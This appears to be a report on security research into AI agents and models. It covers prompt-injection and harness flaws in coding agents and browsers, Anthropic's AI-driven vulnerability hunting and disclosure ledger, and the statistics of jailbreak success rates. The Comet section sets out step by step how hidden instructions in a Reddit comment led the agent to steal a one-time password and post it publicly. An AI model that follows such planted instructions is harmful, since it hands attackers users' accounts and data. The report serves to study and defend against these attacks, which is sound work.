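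According to Meged, the common weakness is in the "harness", the software between the model and the outside world that decides what the agent may run. One part marks something as safe, and a later part gives it more power than the first check assumed. These are mostly flaws in AI applications, and some are nearly conventional software flaws. An attacker could exploit one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without writing a prompt. The assistant ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security forged a click from another browser extension with six lines of code and made the assistant read the user's email.

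Almost all these reports demonstrate what an attacker could do, but the security firm Apiiro looked for secrets that had already been exposed. Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" feature stores information in a settings file on the developer's computer, and developers had published such files along with their code. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in those files and another 1,160 in places such as chat transcripts and the history of changes to projects. The cause was an ordinary decision about where to store data, and the model did nothing against anyone's wishes.

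### Brave tests a rival

Brave, which makes a web browser, was developing an AI assistant called Leo that could browse on a user's behalf. To compare Leo's design with others, Brave examined existing products, including Perplexity's competing browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes what they found in Comet in the summer of 2025.

When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, it passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The testers hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. A user who asked for a summary of the page set off the following steps:

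1. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
2. It tried to log in with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time password.
3. It opened the user's email, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the original comment.

The attacker could then take over the account. The user had clicked once.

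Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its account on August 20. Brave then found that the flaw was still not fully fixed, reported it again, and added a note to the post. In October Brave published another attack on Comet, which used text too faint for people to notice in a screenshot. According to PPC Land, Brave gave notice of publication on October 2 and published on October 21. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, could not tell from Brave's October post whether anyone had fixed the flaws it described.

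Brave had an obvious commercial motive, and its post ends by promoting the company's own record on privacy and security. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, which is good evidence that it was real. Rivalry is more likely to have affected which products Brave examined and which comparisons it published. The post gives no result for Leo, although Brave says it began the research to compare Leo with other products.

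Users of other browsers may have benefited too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, published on his website, Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its Atlas browser. He is describing his own influence, but some of the recommendations were specific enough to check, such as asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends an email.

### How the vendors responded

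The clearest difference between the cases is how much the attacker needed to begin with.

| Product and finder | What the attacker needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, NVIDIA | Control of a library the project uses | No change |
| Codex, Novee | An account that can open an issue | Separated the two runs, restricted permissions and changed its guidance; no CVE |
| Claude Code on GitHub, Microsoft | An issue or comment that the agent reads | Fixed in six days |
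| Claude Code, Novee | An account that can open an issue | Several patches and one CVE |
| Claude Code, Kevin Breen | A pull request to a project the developer already trusts | "Works as designed" |
| Gemini CLI, Novee | An account that can open an issue | Patched; new rules on what the agent trusts; a CVE with the maximum severity score |
| Comet, Brave | A comment on a page the user summarises | Quick first fix, then repeated repairs |

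Vendors changed something in every case where a stranger could start the attack with a public post. In both cases where a vendor refused, the attacker or the project already had some trust. Breen, an independent researcher, showed that when a session starts, Claude Code reads a configuration file and launches the program named in it before the user has typed anything. Once a developer has trusted a project, a malicious pull request can use this to run commands on the developer's computer. 송 reports that Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability.

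Vendors have to let a coding agent trust some of a project's contents, because an agent that trusted nothing would be useless. But OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that people understand what they are agreeing to when they trust a project. A developer who approved a project in January may not realise that the approval also covers a stranger's contribution in June.

OpenAI also changed its position on AGENTS.md. In 2025 it planned no changes after NVIDIA's report. After Novee's report, it began running the two stages as separate jobs and advised users to treat instruction files in a project as untrusted input. No published account connects the two decisions. However, OpenAI had based its first answer on the condition that the attacker must already be running code, and Novee's attack did not require that. According to Novee, OpenAI still maintained that the Codex sandbox had worked exactly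 as documented.

Google's fix was the most disruptive for its users. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's warning that some automated workflows might fail silently until their owners updated the lists of permitted tools. Google's decision to accept this disruption and the severity score of 10.0 both suggest that it took the flaw seriously.

Severity scores for the same flaw can differ. WatchStack, a vulnerability database, lists CVE-2026-54316 with a score of 6.0 (medium) from Anthropic and 9.1 (critical) from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The two organisations used different versions of the scoring system, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but their judgements also differ. Anthropic's score is based on an attack that requires particular conditions and some action by a user, and that only lets the attacker read data. The higher score is based on an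 attack that requires no user action and also lets the attacker alter data. Anthropic seems right that the attacker can only read data, because the published description mentions only stealing data. In its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanks Novee for reporting the flaw.

Sources disagree on whether vendors have fixed everything. Witts says that all of Novee's findings have patches. 송 says there is no published fix for the quoted-text flaw in Claude Code and no new version of Codex to install. Both may be right if Anthropic and OpenAI blocked the attacks by changing how their own projects use the agents. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that other organisations with similar setups may still be exposed. Customers may therefore need to change their own setups even after a vendor has fixed its own project.

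### What Mindgard's tally can establish

The security firm Mindgard has reported 156 vulnerabilities in 38 products from 24 vendors since mid-2025, according to its running total, *Disclosures*. Vendors accepted 132 of them, or 85 percent, and Mindgard has confirmed fixes for 98.

These numbers are more informative than a bare count of findings because they show that Mindgard sends its reports to vendors and that, by its own account, most vendors agree with most of them. They also imply that 34 accepted flaws had no confirmed fix. The other 24 reports may have been rejected or gone unanswered, and the page does not distinguish between the two.

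Nobody outside the firm can check most of its count. The first 15 entries on the list are labeled "Upcoming" and give only a title and the vendor's name. Like CVE counts, the totals don't reflect severity. Some outcomes also don't fit the categories well. OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's Codex report and agreed that the attack was possible but changed nothing, so a firm could honestly count the report as accepted or leave it out.

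Judging by their titles, the same 15 entries are all conventional software flaws. Six are in NVIDIA software, five in Anyscale's Ray Serve, three in the Python library Joblib and one in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. They include memory errors, missing authentication and ways to forge web headers. This software runs or stores AI models, so the page can reasonably call its targets AI systems and tools, but someone could find all of these flaws without prompting a model. The vendors' acceptance of 132 reports is therefore not evidence that Mindgard has found 132 faults in how AI models behave.

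### Why teams pick the targets they do

Several teams say they choose popular products. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of the security firm Cymulate, examines Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot because many people use them and few researchers had explored their weaknesses. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* tests Claude Code and Codex. The institute sells no security products, but it also cites adoption, referring to a survey in which nearly half of the people using AI agents chose Claude Code for complex coding tasks.

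This attention raises the number of published flaws in popular products. RyotaK's 50 bypasses, for example, reflect his persistence as well as Claude Code's weaknesses.

Access also affects which targets teams choose, though their statements only partly support this. Microsoft's testers first had an AI model probe Claude Code from the outside, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after giving the model the code of Anthropic's tool and directing its work. Microsoft also notes that projects publish the files that configure their agents, so an attacker can see in advance what an agent is allowed to do. It is reasonable to infer that teams tend to choose targets they can read. For example, they can read much of the software around Claude, but not the trained network inside it.

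Legal access probably influences the choice of target in the same way. Microsoft reported its finding through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and Anthropic's advisory credits Novee's account there. A vendor that invites reports makes testing safer for outsiders, at least for the kinds of flaw it has agreed to accept. None of these teams says this decided its choice of target.

Nearly all the published attacks end with an unmistakable result, such as a stolen key or remote control of a computer, although no team says it prefers harm it can demonstrate. A vendor can repeat the steps and see the result. An agent that occasionally exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it would be much harder to report this way, because the tester might be unable to reproduce the behaviour. That probably helps explain why none of these reports describes a search for misaligned behaviour, even though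 coding agents have the access to do real damage.

The evidence that companies test the products they use themselves is weaker. In its posts, NVIDIA discusses the risks of coding agents to businesses in general and does not say whether its own engineers use Codex or Cursor. Microsoft and Brave had a more direct interest. Microsoft owns GitHub, where it had seen people attempting prompt injection against several vendors' agents, and Brave was about to build the same kind of assistant as Perplexity's.

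## Vulnerability searches in open-source software

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gives Claude models the source code of web browsers, operating systems and video decoders and asks them to find security flaws, which the team then reports to the code's maintainers. Because the target is ordinary software rather than an AI model, most of the flaws are conventional. The results show what a model can do when asked, but they are not evidence that it is aligned, because a misaligned model could find the same memory errors.

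Anthropic publishes far more figures about this work than Microsoft, NVIDIA or Google give about faults in their own products.

### From 500 flaws to Firefox

Anthropic announced the first large batch of vulnerabilities in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it debuggers and fuzzers (tools that feed a program random input to make it fail) but no instructions for using them. The model found more than 500 high-severity flaws. The Axios article *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reports that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher validated each one.

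The team concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. Such an error usually crashes the program or triggers a standard checking tool, so the testers could quickly tell a real bug from a false report. A faulty permission check is harder to confirm because the program keeps running. Focusing on memory corruption kept false reports down, but it makes the 500 flaws weak evidence of how well the model finds other kinds.

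One of the flaws was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose programmers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns and inserts an extra marker when the table is full. Claude worked out that someone could fill the table on purpose, making the output larger than the input, so that it overflowed the space reserved for it. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find the right sequence of steps by chance.

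The work on Firefox began as a test of Claude. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to solving a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so they wanted a harder test. They picked Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested. Opus 4.6 could reproduce many old Firefox flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to find new ones in the current version.

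The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and by the time the team had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, then invited the team to send everything in bulk without checking each report. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

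The team sent Mozilla 112 reports in total, and Anthropic later wrote that every one was a true positive. This is consistent with the figure of 22 security flaws, because a crash can be a real bug without being useful to an attacker. Reading "true positive" as "security flaw" would overestimate the result about fivefold.

### The search with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began a much larger search with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the method. The team puts a project and its source code in a container with no internet connection. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each starting from a different file and essentially prompted to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, forms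 a guess, runs the program to test it, and writes either a bug report or a statement that it found nothing. Finally, another copy reads each report and filters out trivial bugs.

This method turned up a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video tool that Microsoft's red team had found out of date in one of the company's applications. A video frame can consist of several slices. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice each part of the frame belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 for parts that don't belong to a slice yet. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but if an attacker makes one with 65,536, one slice has the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats unassigned space as part of that slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn this into a working attack. Their several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and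 also found other flaws.

Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had turned the Firefox bugs into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The original test environment lacked some of Firefox's defences, including its sandbox, so these numbers are a better measure of progress between models than of danger to Firefox users.

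Anthropic chose targets that suited its measurements and mattered to the public. Previously unknown flaws cannot have been in the training data, heavily audited code makes a hard test, and memory errors are easy to confirm. Much of the internet depends on this software, so repairing the flaws is also useful.

### What the dashboard counts

Alongside the model announcement, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to the model so that they can secure their own software. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only the company's own search of open-source code. The November 2 update (Anthropic, 2026) gives a count for each stage between a model flagging a possible flaw and the flaw being repaired.

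- **Candidates: 37,966.** These are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone checked them.
- **Reviewed: 6,376.** Outside security firms tried to reproduce these.
- **Confirmed valid: 6,009.** The firms judged these to be real, which gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent.
- **Reported: 5,087 across 680 projects.** Of these, 1,862 had been through the firms' review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, without that review.
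- **Acknowledged: 3,635.** Maintainers responded to these reports.
- **Patched: 629.** Maintainers released a fix for these, about 12 percent of the flaws reported.

The 94.2 percent figure covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed. It does not apply to the 3,225 direct reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives. It also may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic sends the firms the findings it considers most severe, not a random sample.

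Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts reviewed findings as "valid" even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real but confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical. In an April sample of only 198 reports, reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating 89 percent of the time.

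The recent rise in the true positive rate is also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August 26 figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, or 91.4 percent. By November 2, the reviewed total had risen by 1,368 and the valid total by 1,433. Each new review can add at most one valid finding, so somebody must have revised earlier verdicts or changed the count. Anthropic's update notes do not explain the discrepancy.

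The first dashboard appeared on May 22. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) quoted its figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
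| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic tripled the number of reports, and the share with a patch doubled. But the number of candidate vulnerabilities that no maintainer had heard about also grew, from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Many of those would turn out to be duplicates, harmless or wrong, but someone has to check them to find out how many.

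### Why patches lag

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before publication. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic missed those fixes. Many were also overloaded; several had told Anthropic so, and some had asked it to slow down.

By November, the 90-day window explains much less of the shortage of patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. Unannounced fixes and later corrections to the count make this estimate rough, but their effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

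Anthropic's own comparison suggests that patching is limited by the people available to do it. The company's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were repairing their own code. An open-source fix often depends on a volunteer, who has to understand a stranger's report, write a change that breaks nothing else, and release it. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

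Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. In August, it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic is also one of the roughly 20 founders of Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June with backing from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well.

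A patch is not the end of the process either, since users still have to install it. The dashboard does not measure that.

### Committing to findings in advance

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but if it reports only totals, people have to take its word for them. Its partial solution is a ledger of hashes, which are short strings that a computer calculates from documents. The same document always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. There is no practical way to reconstruct a document from its hash.

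For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic writes a document that gives the project, the flaw's location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce it. It publishes the document's hash before or after it tells the maintainer, but before the details are public. After it sends the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the document since it published the hash.

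The match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. It also doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated the hash. The ledger held 7,349 entries on November 2, so most of the 37,966 candidates were not in it. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date, and cannot check whether the finding was a duplicate, a mistake or something else.

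The ledger is useful to outsiders only if Anthropic eventually publishes the details of its entries, and the company has fallen behind. On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

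The same announcement shortens the deadlines. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will normally publish after 30 days if the flaw is high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. If a patch appears, Anthropic will wait 30 days rather than 45 before giving full technical details. Anthropic says other people's models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for three months. That is a good argument for speed, but the shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers who are already missing the longer one. The policy allows extensions and sets no fixed timetable for flaws that are unusually hard to fix.

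Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has authorisation to test. The need for authorisation helps explain why open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, dominate the public figures. The April search also included some closed-source software, which the team examined offline and within the rules of the relevant bug bounties.

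The policy also says that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed each report. By November, 63 percent of reports had gone out without the outside firms' review. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of them, but the dashboard doesn't show how many. Carlini and colleagues had promised in April that the company would announce in advance any loosening of human review. Anthropic has been open about the change, but it first reported the practice in May, after it had already sent 1,129 unvetted reports. It says it did so at the maintainers' request.

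In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, notes that these projects receive reports nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company does this because it had managed to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

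### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the programme since April. In June, he calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its existing candidates at its pace so far. He warned that attackers might find some of the same flaws first, and noticed that ten findings had already passed the 90-day deadline. The backlog has since grown, and Anthropic has acknowledged the missed deadlines.

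His November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher, and some of its arguments are weaker. Garrity compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. But maintainers had heard about only 5,087 of those findings, and they could not fix flaws they had not heard about. The number of fixes is also uncertain, because the ledger marks 217 findings as fixed while the dashboard counts 629 as patched. The gap may exist because Anthropic waits after a patch before revealing a finding, but neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck explains it.

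The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the increase seems to point to a different problem from the one Garrity describes. He takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same bugs. Anthropic says that many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, which would also explain why the number of direct reports fell. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic put that number at nearly 5,000 in October, and the November dashboard lists 3,225. Overworked maintainers apparently received well over a thousand reports that repeated another one.

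The best public evidence about the quality of unreviewed reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Anthropic sent him 45 reports, and his published tally covers 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still awaiting a decision, so he rejected about three quarters of those he had decided. Garrity uses this tally to question the 94.2 percent rate, but that rate covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, and he attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner. Curl is also a single project that people have examined very thoroughly. Still, the tally is a reason not to apply the 94.2 percent rate to reports sent without review.

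Garrity counts 442 CVEs that he can attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026, and says attackers have exploited only two of them. He sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and has wondered whether the launch was mainly marketing. But the programme is supposed to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so the low number of exploited flaws is consistent with either unimportant flaws or successful repairs.

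Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on November 11. Its announcement five days later covered overdue findings and the burden on maintainers but did not mention VulnCheck. Maintainers want different things. Mozilla asked for everything at once, while other projects asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg has been publishing his verdicts.

### Big Sleep and PandasAI

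Google has a similar programme called Big Sleep, a joint project of its DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero, its team for finding unknown software flaws. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws in open-source software.

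In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90-day deadline expires. Big Sleep joined the trial. The notice contains no technical details, but it lets outsiders see at once which vendor has a flaw to fix and whether the deadline has passed. Anthropic's ledger does not allow this, because Anthropic withholds the project's name until the disclosure period ends. But the ledger gives attackers no hint about where to look, and Anthropic's hash fixes the content of the finding in advance.

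NVIDIA's testers also found a flaw in open-source software, but their target included AI. They reported CVE-2024-12366 in PandasAI, a library that turns questions into code. The flaw would not exist without a model that writes the code, which makes it a fault of an AI application, unlike the conventional flaws in FFmpeg and SQLite, and more informative about the security of AI products than thousands of memory errors.

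### Findings held back

In July 2026 Anthropic extended its searches from programming errors to the mathematics of encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or website is authentic). HAWK's designers had submitted it to NIST, the US standards institute, as a candidate designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

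Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that speeds up the search for a secret key. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover the key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. The research took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

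Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack, with demonstration code, on July 28. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result was much harder to confirm. It speeds up an attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack still requires far too many resources to carry out. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

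Neither result endangered anyone, because no product used HAWK and the AES attack does not work on the full cipher. In the same article, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke encryption that people were using.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

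There are good reasons to treat these findings differently from HAWK. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no maintainer can release a patch. Organisations have to replace the algorithms with newer ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect this to take until the first half of 2027 in their own systems. A 30-day deadline would expose everyone who had not finished replacing the algorithms.

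Outsiders have some evidence that the findings are real. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) referred to the discoveries on December 2, when it told operators of national security systems to switch to the newer encryption immediately. The technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid. But independent cryptographers cannot test that judgement or determine how much of the work was done by the models rather than the researchers.

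The joint statement does not include a hash of the findings, although Anthropic publishes hashes for thousands of less serious flaws. A hash would have let outsiders later check what the companies knew in December 2026, without revealing the attack now.

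## Measured attacks on models and what the rates prove

The same attack on a model can work on one try and fail on the next, so testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a given scoring rule. To measure it, they choose a method of attack, a set of goals (such as getting a model to explain how to set up a phishing site), the number of tries per goal, and a judge, which is the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success.

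Each choice can change the rate while the model stays the same. For example, a model tested with 100 harmful requests might always refuse 50 of them and have a 2 percent chance of complying with each of the other 50 every time someone asks. The table shows the expected share of the 100 requests that produce at least one success, first with a perfect judge and then with a judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless replies.

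| Tries per request | Perfect judge | Judge with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | 43% | Nearly 100% |

A tester could honestly report that this model fails on 1 percent of requests or on nearly half of them, and a careless one could report that it fails on all of them. The judge's errors matter more as the tries increase, because every refusal is another chance for a false alarm. (The example assumes that false alarms happen at random. A real judge may keep making the same mistake on the same kind of reply, so its errors would add up more slowly.)

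The attack method can matter just as much. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT‑Red, succeeded far more often than human testers did against the same model.

### Comparing rates from different tests

In January 2026, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They said a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately.

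One study compared two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The other method, which the study introduced, changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The study reported success rates of 31 percent for GCG and 89 percent for its own method. But it used one reply per request for GCG, and the most promising of 392 replies for its own method. If each try has just a 1 percent chance of working, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98 percent of the time.

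Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20 percent under nearly all the settings. Most of the apparent advantage came from taking many replies under settings that made them vary.

One study tried the crudest attack, sending 160 unaltered requests 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. Another study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's success may have come from repeated tries.

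Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft researchers found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A model that sensibly answers such requests gets a worse safety score.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half of all requests, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. If it catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones, it will report a harmful reply rate of 46 percent. If those figures are 90 and 30 percent for the second model, it will report 60 percent, a 14-point gap between equally safe models. Researchers found a similar problem in practice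 when their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The argument applies to comparisons, not to using red teaming to show that a failure is possible. NVIDIA needed only one working attack to show that a malicious library could redirect Codex. Developers can still compare two versions of a model if they use the same goals, attacks and number of tries, and check the judge separately on each version.

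### What a clean result is worth

Developers often cite tests in which a model did nothing harmful as evidence that it is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs worked out how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the riskier one, it produces something harmful on a share *p* of test prompts. Under the safer one, the share is *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. With *r* = 0.5, for example, the safer model causes harm half as often. A riskier model gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and a safer one with probability 1 − *rp*. If the prompts are independent, the probabilities multiply, so *n* clean results in a row give a likelihood ratio of

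[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is the riskier kind by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 percent, a clean run gives a ratio of about 0.07. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that the model is the riskier kind at 7 percent. With *p* = 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77 and the same person would put the chance at 44 percent.

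| Harm rate *p* of the riskier model | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Chance that the riskier model passes all 520 | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Choosing a smaller *r* still leaves the test weak. Even if the alternative is a perfectly safe model, with *r* = 0, a clean run at *p* = 0.1 percent lowers the ratio only to 0.59. The riskier model would pass 59 percent of the time, so passing is weak evidence that a model is the safer one.

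The same mathematics applies to a model that acts against its user's wishes when nobody is attacking it. If it does so once in 10,000 tasks, it has a 95 percent chance of completing 520 tasks without doing so. A company that runs millions of tasks would still see hundreds of cases.

A single failure can be weaker evidence of risk than it looks. At *p* = 1 percent, one harmful reply in 520 gives a ratio of about 0.15, which still favours the safer model, because the riskier one should have failed about five times. At *p* = 0.1 percent, one failure gives a ratio of 1.54, which is modest evidence of risk. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and that a developer can calculate which case applies before running the test.

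A clean run also puts an upper limit on the harm rate, without comparing rival hypotheses. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. That limit may not be reassuring for a rare but catastrophic harm.

Kaur notes that the mathematics is elementary and dates to 1983. The weak point is the harm rates, because nobody knows them for the most serious harms, and they depend on who is asking and how. Finding no harm on one set of prompts puts no limit on harm in real use unless the test resembles real use. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' prompts may be closer to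 the benchmarks.

### Independence, and attacks that work on everything

The formula multiplies the evidence from each prompt, which is valid only if the prompts are approximately independent. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within families. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153. In the 1 percent case, the ratio would then rise from 0.07 to roughly 0.46, and strong evidence of safety would become weak evidence. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the formula gives only an approximation.)

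Attempts by human red teamers are even less independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch. Anthropic's 25 attempts on Claude Code likewise tested a single attack.

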